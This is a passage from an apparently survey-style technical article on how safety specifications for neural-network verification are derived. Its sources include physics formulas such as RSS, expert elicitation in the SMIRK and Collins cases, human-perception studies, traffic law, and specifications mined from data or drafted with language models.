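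The follower's braking has a large effect on the result. The last column below assumes cars 5 metres long, all keeping the minimum gap.

| Follower's assumed braking | Minimum gap | Gap in time | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 103 m | 3.4 s | 1,000 |
| 6 m/s² | 60 m | 2.0 s | 1,660 |
| 8 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 s | 2,470 |

A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, so a rule based on 4 m/s² would halve that flow if everyone followed it. Physics cannot determine whether the added safety justifies the lost capacity. The Mobileye proposal left the values to regulators and allowed them to differ between automated cars and human drivers. Until regulators set them, each developer chooses its own.

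One way to choose the parameters is to fit the formula to recorded driving, as researchers have done with data from Shanghai and German motorways. This makes the rule compatible with existing traffic, but it can build current habits into the definition of safety. Drivers who keep the commonly taught two-second gap leave 60 metres at 30 m/s, which corresponds to braking at 6 m/s². A one-second gap would satisfy the formula only if the assumed braking were 9.3 m/s², close to the limit of good tyres on a dry road. Tailgaters do not brake better than other drivers, and ordinary recordings contain few emergency stops showing how hard people can brake. Tests of the vehicle's brakes on different surfaces would be better evidence for b_min.

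The assumptions about the leader matter just as much. On a wet road that limits both cars' braking to 4 m/s², the necessary gap is 47 metres, so a follower at 60 metres is safe even though its designers assumed 6 m/s². If the leader has better tyres and brakes at 6 m/s², the necessary gap is 84 metres, and the follower hits the leader. If the leader hits a wall and stops instantly, the necessary gap is 159 metres. RSS excludes that case because it requires the follower to allow only for reasonable behaviour by others, and people have to decide what counts as reasonable.

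### Invariant sets and Lyapunov functions

The safe regions for aircraft and the minimum gap for cars both rely on invariant sets. A set C is invariant if the controlled system cannot leave it. If C contains every starting state and no harmful one, the system is safe forever, and the proof needs to consider only a single step:

for all s, if s is in C then F(s, f(s)) is in C.

Here f is the network and F gives the state one time step later. The network appears only once, so a verifier can check the property if it can also handle F. Cleaveland and colleagues use the safe regions this way in their proofs.

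A Lyapunov function V is instead used to prove that a system settles at a target. It measures the distance from the target, and the property requires it to fall at every step. Suppose a cruise-control network receives the speed error e and changes the speed by f(e) every second. With V = e², the property is (e + f(e))² < e² for every e except 0, which holds if f(e) lies strictly between 0 and −2e. A car travelling 4 m/s too fast may therefore slow down by almost 8 m/s within a second, which is emergency braking, because the property covers stability and not comfort.

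Engineers often train a second network to serve as V or to mark the boundary of C. The verifier checks this certificate as well as the controller, so a bad certificate only makes the proof fail. Nobody checks F, H or the starting states in the same way. In LSNC-ReLU, for instance, the verifier would not catch an error in the small network that models the drone's motion.

Rounding also causes trouble, because V falls by less and less as the system approaches its target. The 2026 competition needed a rule for such borderline results. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample whose outputs meet its conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points but does not count as proof that another tool was wrong.

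### Power-flow limits

Power grids suit physical specifications better than traffic does, because there are no other drivers whose behaviour engineers have to guess. At each node, the power that generators supply minus the power that customers draw must equal the power that leaves along the lines. On a line without losses, the flow from node 1 to node 2 is

P = V₁V₂ sin(δ₁ − δ₂)/X,

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages, δ₁ and δ₂ their phase angles, and X the line's reactance (its resistance to changes in current). A network that predicts generator settings must satisfy the balance at every node for every pattern of demand in a chosen range.

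A trained network's predictions never satisfy the balance exactly, so someone has to choose a tolerance. As the second section described, the tolerance in ml4acopf was set by how easily an attack could break the property. An engineer could derive a better value from the largest mismatch that the grid's generators can correct automatically. People also decide how hot a line may get, how far voltages may drift, and which patterns of demand to include. A proof covers only the chosen range of demand, so it does not cover a heatwave that pushes demand outside that range.

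### What the equations assume about perception

All of these specifications start from quantities that sensors have measured. Bak and Tran assume perfect knowledge of both aircraft, as do the ACAS X proofs, and the RSS formula takes the gap and the speeds as given. Engineers can use the formula to work out how accurate the measurements must be. If a car measures its leader's speed as 32 m/s when the true speed is 30, the formula gives a minimum gap of 95 metres instead of 103. Adding 8 metres to the gap would cover that error, provided someone can guarantee that the error never exceeds 2 m/s.

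No margin covers an object that the car fails to detect. If a camera network misses a pedestrian, the braking controller receives no distance and can satisfy its property without braking. To rule this out, the specification would have to require the network to report a pedestrian whenever one is in view, but equations of motion don't define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Although physics can supply part of an image specification, as in MetaRoom's regions for camera motion, a person still has to label the image at the centre of each region.

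## What do experts contribute, and how reliable is it?

Engineers can calculate from the equations of motion how early a car must brake for a pedestrian, but someone still has to decide who counts as a pedestrian, how often the camera network may miss one, and how often the car may brake unnecessarily. In expert elicitation, engineers get these decisions from domain experts such as safety analysts, pilots and maintenance staff.

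Writing a formal specification usually takes four steps. A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong. Engineers then write a requirement for the whole system in words, derive a requirement for the learned component from it, and turn that into a property with numbers that a program can check. Two published cases cover different parts of this process. The developers of SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system from the first section, documented how they got from hazards to numbers, but they tested the result instead of proving it. Collins Aerospace used a verifier on a network that predicts how long aircraft parts will last, but the published properties come with little explanation of their numbers.

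### From a hazard to a number

SMIRK runs only in a simulator. Its developers came from six Swedish organisations and followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York process for arguing that a learned component is safe. AMLAS has six stages and requires 34 pieces of evidence, from a description of the system to a log of its errors.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes a workshop with all six organisations that identified two hazards: the system may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for a "ghost". Either may be fatal, but the driver can still brake in the first case and has almost no chance to intervene in the second. The system requirement that SMIRK must brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian covers both hazards.

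The developers split this sentence into two requirements for the learned component. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away. The "only if" became the first section's rule about unfamiliar input. That rule is weaker than the original "only if", because a bush that looks like a pedestrian from the training data could still trigger the brakes. A separate limit on false detections covers that case.

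The next step was to choose numbers, and the developers gave a source for nearly all of them.

| Requirement | Stated origin |
|---|---|
| Act when a collision is under 4 seconds away | An earlier system, confirmed with researchers in Luxembourg and checked against braking distances |
| 93% accuracy within 80 metres | An example in the AMLAS guidance, then validated in SMIRK's own tests |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres | Inspired by an earlier paper |
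| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 metres | Inspired by the same paper |
| At most one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of sequences | Adapted from a detector for pedestrian crossings |
| Position correct to within 50 centimetres | Adapted from the same detector |
| At least 10 images per second | A faster network would barely shorten the braking distance |

Anyone can check the figures of four seconds and ten images per second. SMIRK's top speed is 70 km/h, at which a car covers 78 metres in four seconds and needs about 24 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². The car moves about 2 metres between images, so a faster network would gain little. The 93% figure is harder to defend because tests can show that a network reaches it, but whether it is enough depends on how many collisions people will accept.

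Numbers from different sources may also be mismatched. Suppose a network misses 7% of pedestrians within 80 metres, and each miss is independent of the others. It will then miss at least two images in about 4% of five-image sequences, which exceeds the 1% limit. To meet that limit, it could miss only about 3.3% of images. Real misses tend to come in runs, because a pedestrian who is hard to see in one image is usually still hard to see a tenth of a second later. If every miss lasted a whole sequence, the network could miss only 1% of images. The sequence requirement is therefore much stricter in practice than the 93% detection requirement, and nobody would notice this by reading the two separately.

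The limit on false detections also looks stricter than it is. An object on a collision course for four seconds appears in 40 images. At 0.1% per image, again assuming independence, the chance of at least one false detection is about 4%. Other checks may stop the system from braking on a false detection, but a safety analyst could judge a requirement for each encounter more easily than one for each image.

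### What the reviewers found

Once the requirements were stable, the developers held a formal inspection. Reviewers with different specialisms read the document separately, then met to compare their lists of problems. The inspection led to two new requirements, that the network must recognise pedestrians of any size and that it must recognise them whatever their appearance. A team of automotive specialists had left both out of the first draft.

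The developers also compared the reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems remained. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 problems, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 40% of the first one's problems, so those 8 are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together, the reviewers have found 14, so about 6 remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are about equally easy to find. It will be too low if the reviewers all tend to miss the same problems.

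Some gaps in SMIRK were deliberate. Its operational design domain, the conditions in which the developers intend it to work, is a rural road on a clear day with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The developers limited the posture requirement to upright people, so it doesn't cover someone who has fallen in the road. They based the mix of pedestrians on the simulator's catalogue of figures rather than on accident statistics. The eight figures include one child and one construction worker, who is a man, and none of them uses a wheelchair.

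SMIRK's chain ends in test targets such as "93% accuracy", which are averages over a set of images and not properties for a verifier.

### Proving properties of a bearing-life predictor

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) report *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the agency's joint project with Collins, which applied formal methods to a Collins network. The network takes a window of recent sensor readings from a part such as a bearing and estimates the part's remaining useful life. Maintenance staff on the ground would use the estimate. If it is too long, a worn bearing may stay in service, and if it is too short, the airline throws away a good one.

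Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, turn requirements such as stability and monotonicity into mathematical properties. They thank two people, Eric DeWind and David Larsen, for feedback on the estimator and its properties, and for data on how bearings degrade. The properties in the annual verification competition are of three types:

- **Robustness:** between 2 and 16 of the inputs shift by 5 to 40% from a test point, and the estimate must not change too much.
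- **Monotonicity:** readings shift by 5 to 20% in the direction of more wear, and the estimate must not rise.
- **If-then:** when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

Ladner and colleagues give no reason for any of these percentages, which already appeared in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). They also don't state how much the estimate may change. They say the if-then properties vary in complexity with the width of their ranges, which suggests that at least some of the numbers were chosen to give the tools both easy and hard problems.

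As with camera noise, the sensor's known error could justify a shift of 5%, but 40% is much harder to justify. If vibration really rises by 40%, the bearing may be failing, and the estimate ought to fall sharply. A property that requires a steady estimate in that case would be too strict, because it would rule out the warning the network is meant to give.

The word "robustness" has more than one meaning here. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk about Collins's work, uses "stability" for the response to small disturbances around known data points and "robustness" for the response to inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. The competition's robustness property is what Cofer calls stability, so an engineer using Cofer's definition would read "robustness proved" and wrongly believe that the proof covered unusual flight conditions.

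### From every bearing to the test data

A maintenance expert would state monotonicity for all bearings at all times. That is difficult to prove, so Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replace it with a set of local properties at points in the test data. For a single reading r, such a property could take this form:

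for all r′, if r ≤ r′ ≤ 1.2r then f(r′) ≤ f(r).

Suppose the test data contain vibration readings of 1.0 and 1.5, and the local properties cover 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.5 to 1.8. If the network predicts 300 hours at 1.2 and 350 hours at 1.4, it has predicted a longer life for a more worn bearing, but neither property covers 1.4. The formula also compares each reading only with the test point, so it would accept a network that predicts 400 hours at 1.0, 300 at 1.1 and 350 at 1.2. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues leave the question of how much the local properties can miss to future work.

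The expert's rule may rest on a false assumption, such as that lower vibration always means a healthier bearing. Vibration in a damaged bearing can fall for a time as the rolling parts smooth the edges of a new pit, then rise again. A bearing specialist would probably know this, but a verification engineer told only that "more wear means less life" might not. The formula has no clear meaning until both agree on which sensor reading represents wear.

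### Structured English

People can make many mistakes when translating a requirement from words into a formula. NASA's FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool) is designed to reduce that risk. The user writes each requirement in restricted English, with separate fields for when it applies, what triggers it, which component it concerns, how quickly the component must respond and what it must do. FRET then translates the sentence into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and shows the user a diagram of what the sentence means.

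SMIRK's main requirement might become: "Whenever pedestrian_ahead & time_to_collision < 4 the detector shall immediately satisfy pedestrian_reported." The corresponding formula is

G((pedestrian_ahead ∧ time_to_collision < 4) → pedestrian_reported),

where G means "at every moment". If the user writes "when" instead of "whenever", the requirement applies only at the moment when the condition becomes true. A detector that reported the pedestrian once and then lost sight of him would satisfy it. In ordinary English, few people would notice the difference between the two words.

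FRET can reveal this kind of misunderstanding, but it cannot determine whether four seconds is the right limit. It also needs an outside source for the value of "pedestrian_ahead". A simulator can supply that value from the position where it placed the pedestrian, but on a real road the only source may be the detector under test.

### Measuring what people can recognise

For vision, researchers can measure a threshold instead of asking an expert for one. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the principle that a change to a picture should not affect a machine's decision if it does not affect a person's.

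Hu and colleagues first chose which image changes to study, using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, from the light source to the camera. They kept the 954 entries that relate to changes in a single image. Two software libraries offered 50 ways of altering a picture, and 45 of these matched a hazard on the list. Of those, 31 could vary smoothly from weak to strong. They narrowed these to eight to avoid covering the same hazard twice: colour shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise.

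They then needed a common scale, since "20% brighter" and "20% more frost" are not comparable. They based it on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing measure that estimates how much of a picture's visible information survives a change:

Δ = 1 − VIF,

with Δ set to 0 if people could not see the change or if it improved the picture. A value near 1 means that almost nothing survives. For one photograph of a car, a change in brightness scored 0.507 and a blur scored 0.985.

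About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in altered pictures. From their answers, Hu and colleagues estimated how far each change could go before it affected human performance. For frost, the limit was 0.84 if people had to be correct, but 0.91 if they only had to give the same answer as for the original picture. So the limit for the same change and task depends on what the engineer wants to preserve.

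Each limit becomes a requirement on the network. For frost, the network must be at least as accurate on pictures with Δ up to 0.84 as on the originals. Hu and colleagues checked 13 pre-trained image classifiers against these requirements and report finding weaknesses that existing methods missed. In their illustrations, the widely used classifier ResNet50 failed to recognise a car after changes in contrast, blur and noise that people coped with easily.

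These limits are much better justified than a radius of 8/255, and they cover far larger changes. But the requirement is about averages, so a network that labels 900 of 1,000 clear pictures correctly can pass by labeling 900 of the frosted ones correctly, even if its errors now include every white car. Hu and colleagues check the requirement by generating altered pictures and running the network on them, so a pass is not a proof about every picture within the limit. To attempt such a proof, someone would first have to encode VIF in a form that verifiers can handle.

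The human baseline also has weaknesses. Recognising a car in a still picture is easier than noticing one in the rain at 100 km/h, and a limit for cars may not suit children or cyclists. Hu and colleagues also removed some checklist entries, including those about changes over time, which matter a good deal for a moving vehicle. Still, their method replaces a guess about human perception with a repeatable measurement.

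### When drivers break the formula

Traffic law looks like a ready-made specification, because lawmakers and courts have spent decades refining it. In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger, Mayer and Althoff translated German motorway rules into temporal logic, using court decisions to fill in what the law leaves open. They then checked the formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

Such checks invariably find drivers who break the rules, and it isn't obvious whether the drivers or the formulas are wrong. German law requires a driver to keep a gap that is normally large enough to stop behind the vehicle in front, even if it brakes suddenly. In a formula, "large enough" has to become a distance. At 108 km/h (30 m/s), there are several candidates:

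| Reading of the rule | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Half the speedometer reading, in metres (a German rule of thumb) | 54 m |
| The point at which German fines for following too closely begin | 27 m |
| Equal brakes and a reaction time of 1 second | 30 m |
| The RSS formula with the follower braking at 4 m/s², as in the previous section | 103 m |

A driver who stays 40 metres behind the next car breaks two of these rules and follows the other two. A researcher could therefore report a high or low rate of violations from the same recording of a busy motorway, depending on the formula.

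Rules also need exceptions. If another car cuts in, the driver behind may suddenly be too close without having done anything wrong, so Maierhofer and colleagues allow that driver some time to restore the gap. Without this exception, the formula would wrongly count the driver behind as breaking the rule. The same law forbids the driver in front to brake hard "without compelling reason", and an engineer would have to list the reasons that qualify. A ball rolling into the road would probably be on the list, but a missed exit would not.

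One way to tell whether a violation reflects bad driving or a bad formula is to vary the threshold and the exceptions and see which violations remain. A driver who follows at 15 metres for a whole kilometre violates all four versions in the table, and so is clearly at fault. If a violation appears in only one version, a lawyer should review it before anyone trains or tests a car against that version.

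### What experts notice and what they miss

Experts seem most reliable when they name an outcome that must never happen. Cofer describes a check of a Boeing collision avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The engineers expected the aircraft to turn away from an intruder that was flying in the same direction and dangerously close, within 2,750 metres. The network always did so. But when an intruder was approaching and already at the minimum distance, the network did not turn away, an error anyone could recognize without a carefully chosen percentage.

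Experts are less reliable at producing a complete list of such outcomes, and learned components make omissions harder to find. In conventional avionics software, engineers write tests from the requirements and then look for code that no test has reached. Unreached code may point to a missing requirement. Cofer explains that this does not work for a neural network, because a few tests exercise practically all of it. A network can therefore reach full coverage even if its specification leaves out a major hazard.

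Experts also struggle where the right answer is a matter of skill. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that chooses the quality of a streamed video based on the state of the connection and how much video is already downloaded. Engineers can write rules for extreme cases, such as not dropping to the lowest quality when the connection is fast and plenty of video is downloaded. In ordinary conditions, several choices may be reasonable, so it is hard to call any of them incorrect.

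## Can specifications be mined from data or written by language models?

Specification mining uses a program to derive properties for a network from data, from another program or from the network itself. For example, experts struggle to say which video quality a streaming service should choose in ordinary conditions, but services used hand-written programs to make this choice long before networks were trained to do so. In place of expert judgment, Chaudhary and colleagues use logs of these programs, which their tool, SpecTRA, turns into properties for the network that replaces the programs.

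### Rules from older programs

Pensieve, a neural network for video streaming, picks one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, for the next four-second chunk of video. SpecTRA mines its properties from two older algorithms for the same task. One chooses mainly by how much video is already in the buffer, and the other predicts the effect of each choice over the next few chunks.

1. SpecTRA divides the range of each input (the buffer and the last three download times) into equal parts, which cuts the input space into small cells.
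2. It keeps the cells in which both algorithms appear often enough in the logs.
3. Of these, it keeps the cells in which the two algorithms between them never chose at least one of the bitrates. The bitrates that they did choose become the allowed outputs.
4. It groups nearby cells and draws the smallest box around each group. The box is the precondition, and the allowed outputs of its cells form the postcondition.

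People still choose the number of parts, how many observations are enough, and how many outputs a property may allow.

For Pensieve, SpecTRA produced 30 properties in under 30 seconds. One allows only 300 or 750 kbps when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and the last three downloads each took roughly 3 to 9 seconds. An engineer can easily see why, since a higher bitrate could make the video stall when the buffer is that low and downloads are that slow.

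The 30 preconditions covered 96% of the states in the buffer-based algorithm's test logs and 59% of those in the predictive algorithm's. Hand-written rules from an earlier study covered 1% and 7%. The buffer-based algorithm satisfied the mined properties in nearly every covered state, but the predictive one violated them in 13%. Violations can occur because a box around a group of cells also includes neighbouring states, where a trusted algorithm may act differently.

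The mined rules lose most of their advantage over the hand-written ones on states the networks themselves reach, because Pensieve's choices lead to different buffers and download times. For three sizes of Pensieve, the mined rules covered 13–26% of the test states, compared with 13–25% for the hand-written rules.

Chaudhary and colleagues then gave the 30 properties to α,β-CROWN. It found counterexamples to 20 of them on the small network, 22 on the medium one and 28 on the big one. Yet in the test logs, the networks obeyed the properties in 97–99% of covered states. The violations may be rare, or some may be impossible in practice. The properties restrict only the buffer and the download times, so the verifier can set every other input to any value within its observed range. It can therefore combine a slow download with a high measured throughput, although a slow download normally means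 low throughput.

Other counterexamples look like real faults. Chaudhary and colleagues used an attack to find one in which the buffer held a single chunk and the last download had been slow, but the big network chose the highest bitrate. The buffer-based algorithm would have chosen the lowest.

The method did much worse on Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data packets. SpecTRA mined a single property from the logs of two standard algorithms: under a wide range of conditions, the sending rate must change. This rules out almost nothing, because Aurora's output is a real number that will almost never be exactly zero. An earlier study had found that Aurora sometimes cuts its rate repeatedly in excellent network conditions until it reaches the minimum, and the mined property allows all of those cuts.

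### Rules from data alone

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) needs only labelled data, not an older algorithm. It trains a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of questions such as "is the first input at most 0.5?". The answers along each path through the tree define a box of inputs. For any input in that box, the property requires the most common label among the box's data. If the output is a number, it must lie within one standard deviation of the box's average output.

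To score a set of properties, they check it against data held back from the mining. A data point is a hit if a property covers it and agrees with its label, an error if a property covers it and disagrees, and a gap if no property covers it. Then

precision = hits / (hits + errors), recall = hits / (hits + gaps),

and the F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In one task, the network predicts the throughput of a mobile network from its last four values:

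| Source of the rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| Uniform grid of boxes | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| AutoSpec's decision tree | 71.9% | 99.97% | 83.6% |

Jin and colleagues present this as a clear win over human-written rules, although the simple grid scored higher than their tree. The F1 score favours mined rules because it counts errors and gaps equally. Errors are more serious, because they cause the network to be verified against a wrong answer, while gaps only leave part of it unchecked. AutoSpec's rules don't match 28% of the data they cover, compared with 10% for the human rules. A specification that covered every input and was wrong about 63% of them would get the same F1 score as the human rules.

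The human rules overtake AutoSpec only when precision gets much more weight than recall. In the standard weighted version of the score, AutoSpec still leads by 76 to 71 when precision counts twice as much as recall. When precision counts four times as much, the human rules lead by 83 to 73. An engineer who wants suggestions for tests might accept the first weighting, but a specification that can block a product should be judged by something closer to the second.

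The human rules were also a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues based them on two rules of thumb, that a steady rise or fall continues and that a stable value stays stable. These rules don't apply when the trend is unclear, so their low recall was predictable. For two other tasks, with 78 and 4,096 inputs, people could not write rules at all. AutoSpec's precision was 99.96% on the first, recognising attacks in network traffic, but only 43% on the second, identifying the beam of a 5G radio from its signal. The F1 score on the second task still reached 60% because the rules had full coverage.

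AutoSpec also gives a statistical lower bound on each property's accuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true accuracy is at least the accuracy measured on N data points minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). For 50,000 points and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.55 percentage points.

This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, because "accuracy" here counts every data point outside the box as correct. A property that covers one point in a thousand is 99.9% accurate even if it is wrong about every point it covers. This helps explain how all the 5G rules could pass the test of their guarantees. The formula also assumes that someone fixed the property before looking at the data, but AutoSpec derives it from the same data.

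### Patterns inside the network

A third source is the network's own neurons. Geng and colleagues, who showed how little of the test data verifiable norm balls reach, proposed replacing the balls with neural activation patterns. They run a trained network on all the training images of one digit and note which hidden neurons are active (above zero) for each image. They keep the neurons that are in the same state for at least 99% of the images. The list of these neurons and their states is the pattern, and the property is:

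for all x, if x produces the pattern for digit 1, then f labels x as 1.

The verifier Marabou proved this property for every possible input, including those far from the training images. Of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, 959 (84%) produce the pattern. The 84% applies only to the digit 1, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of all of MNIST. For each of the other nine digits, between 71% and 82% of test images produce that digit's pattern.

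When Geng and colleagues loosen the pattern by keeping only the neurons that agree on every training image, 99% of the test images of the digit 1 produce it. But this pattern leaves so many neurons free that the verifier can no longer rule out most of the wrong labels, even close to a reference image.

The proof connects the network's internal state to the network's own answer, not to the digit the image really shows, so the 84% doesn't measure how often the network is right. If training had taught the network to read slanted 7s as 1s, those 7s would probably produce the pattern for 1, and the proof would still hold. Across all ten patterns, 24 test images produce the pattern of a digit other than their label, though some MNIST images are hard for people to read too.

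An engineer also can't tell which images a pattern covers without running the network. If she retrains it, the neurons take on different roles and the old pattern no longer means anything.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) enlarges the covered region by dropping neurons from a pattern as long as the verifier can still prove the property. In its example of head-on encounters in ACAS Xu, norm balls around three chosen points covered 4% of the region where the network advises a weak left turn. A reduced pattern learned from the whole region covered 32%, leaving about two-thirds without a proof.

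Prophecy, a tool from NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University, learns patterns with decision trees that test neurons instead of inputs. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) applied the method to one ACAS Xu network and 384,221 encounters. One pattern in the fifth hidden layer accounted for 109,417 encounters in which the network advised "clear of conflict". The verifier proved a version of this pattern within five minutes, after two rounds of tightening.

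They also used such patterns to speed up proofs of properties that people had written. To prove that A implies B, they found a pattern σ in the middle of the network, then proved that A implies σ and σ implies B. For the encounters in Property 10 of the ACAS Xu set, this cut the proof time from 31 minutes to 7. This use of mining is safe because people still supply A and B, and a bad pattern only makes the proof fail.

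*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version of the tool, which proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule covers 78% of the relevant validation images, but the proof covers only a box around the training images that fit the rule. When a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region and tries again. The last region it tries contains a single input, for which the proof cannot fail, so a report that the tool "proved" a rule means little unless it states the final region.

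### A second network as the definition

None of these methods can define a stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, suggest training a second network g to recognise stop signs and using its answer as the precondition for the driving network f:

for all x, if g(x) = "yes" then f(x) = "decelerate".

Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. A verifier can check the property by translating both networks into one set of equations that share the input x. They needed only modest changes to Marabou to do this.

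Xie and colleagues tested a simpler property, that whenever g recognises a certain class, f gives the same label. On MNIST, the verifier found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time. On ten types of German traffic sign, it proved the property for every network. The researchers think this is because they had shrunk the pictures to a low resolution, 16 by 16 pixels. Alternatively, g may rarely recognise a sign, which would make the property almost vacuous. A user should therefore check how many real signs g recognises before trusting a proof.

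Because x can be any image, many counterexamples may look like noise. To exclude these, Xie and colleagues add another specification network, an autoencoder trained to reproduce its input. It reproduces images unlike its training data badly, so the property can ignore any image with a large reproduction error. This error could also define "unlike" in SMIRK's requirement to reject unfamiliar input, but someone must then choose the threshold.

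As in the competition's cGAN benchmark, the proof shows only that two networks agree. If they disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, and a person has to find out which.

### From a sentence to a verifier query

Language models can take over some of the translation that experts and formal-methods specialists now share. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) starts from a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded".

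1. A language model extracts the object (the beak) and the action (cover it).
2. Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from a description, draws a box around the beak in one photograph.
3. The user approves or rejects the box.
4. A program writes the property: any image that differs from the photograph only inside the box, and only through the requested action, must get the same label.

The result is a local robustness property, like a norm ball, that an ordinary verifier can check. Its region follows the beak from one photograph to the next, which a fixed list of pixels cannot do.

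Elboher and colleagues tested the translation on bird photographs and a table of credit applicants, using two small language models, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models extracted the right object or attribute in 85–98% of cases and the right action in 95–100%. Finding the object in the photograph was much harder, succeeding in 55% of cases with the best setting and 23% with the worst. At least one of the four settings found the object in 83% of cases, but the user would have to recognise which one.

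The researchers say they judged the results by hand, as true or false. They don't say who the judges were, whether any were independent, or how many sentences they tried. The figures show that the approach can work, but they aren't enough to estimate an error rate for other sentences. Newer models would probably do better, especially at finding objects.

A correct extraction can still leave parts of the specification undecided. The parser's instructions for images list nine actions, such as adding noise, changing the brightness or removing the object, but not covering part of the object, so the model has to pick the nearest action. The instructions also translate the example "even if the cars are not clear" as added noise, although the user might have meant fog or a dirty lens. None of these sentences specifies how much noise to allow, so someone must still choose a radius.

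One of the paper's examples contains a small mistake of this kind. It turns a rule about applicants "younger than 50" into the condition that age is at most 50, which includes people who are exactly 50. A verifier would prove or refute the wrong rule without revealing the mistake.

Quansah and Bonnah (2026) use a verifier to improve the translation itself. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, they translate sentences into temporal logic, the kind of language that FRET produces, and reward the translating network during training when its output passes the verifier's checks. Such checks can catch formulas that break logical rules, but not a mix-up like the one between "when" and "whenever", where both formulas are valid. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the same limit for ordinary programs, where verification tools offer little help in judging whether a specification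 captures what was intended.

### Does a mined property record the fault?

A common objection to mining is that a property taken from data or from a network may record the fault it should expose. For example, the braking network from the first section returns values from 0.16 to 0.24 between 38 and 42 metres. A mining program could propose that range as a property, and a verifier would prove it at once. But at 30 m/s the car needs 56 metres to stop, so the property requires the network to brake too weakly.

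Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk for data that contain noise or bias. When they tested a network against AutoSpec's rules, they trained it on the same dataset from which they had mined the rules. The test still exposed a case in which the network predicted a sharp fall in throughput after a steady rise. Rules mined from the training data can thus expose where the network failed to learn from the data, but not errors in the data itself.

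The usual way to avoid shared errors is to use separate data. Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably giving it a different design. Suppose the network under test, f, and the specification network, g, each miss 2% of stop signs. If their misses are independent, g recognises 98% of the signs that f misses, and the property covers those signs. If both networks learned from photographs without graffiti, they may miss the same defaced signs, and the property then covers none of f's failures. A second dataset helps only if it has different gaps. Splitting one dataset into parts, as AutoSpec does for its evaluation, leaves the same gaps in every part.

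SpecTRA's specifications are arguably more independent, because they come from older algorithms that people designed by reasoning about the task. But people usually train a network hoping to improve on those algorithms. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their properties as guidance, not strict requirements.

Some evidence supports human review. Gopinath and colleagues converted Prophecy's patterns for ACAS Xu back into ranges of distance, angle and speed, and showed them to experts on the system, who confirmed several as valid and new. One advises "clear of conflict" for a range of encounters between 31,900 and 37,976 feet. Another advises a strong left turn at 499 feet, which, as with Property 5, is too late to keep aircraft at the same altitude safely apart. It would help to know how many rules the experts rejected, because a review adds little if it approves every rule.

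Review works only if people can read the rules. An expert could go through SpecTRA's 30 properties in an afternoon, but nobody could do the same for a list of active neurons or for AutoSpec's 5G rules, whose boxes have 4,096 inputs and come from a tree up to 70 questions deep. Elboher and colleagues give the user an easier task, since almost anyone can see whether a box contains a beak. But the user approves only the box, not the amount of noise, which may matter more.

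The most modest reply is to use mined properties as regression tests, which check whether a new version of a program still behaves like the old one. An engineer mines properties from the current network, retrains it and checks the new version against them. The properties don't have to be right, because a failure only shows that something has changed, and she then decides whether the change is an improvement. For example, if the new braking network commands 0.6 at 40 metres, it fails the mined test because the fault has been fixed.

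This reply answers the objection, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that a proof shows the network is safe. The mined properties also have to be about inputs and outputs, as SpecTRA's and AutoSpec's are, because activation patterns do not carry over to a retrained network.

### Specifications for general AI systems

Some researchers want to extend specifications from single components to general-purpose AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes doing this with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may prove only a bound on the probability of harm.

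The proposal ranks safety specifications by level, from no specification at the bottom to one at the top that would capture everything people might want in every situation. The levels in between range from learned models of human judgment to explicit statements that people can inspect. The proposal's supporters do not think useful guarantees require the top level.

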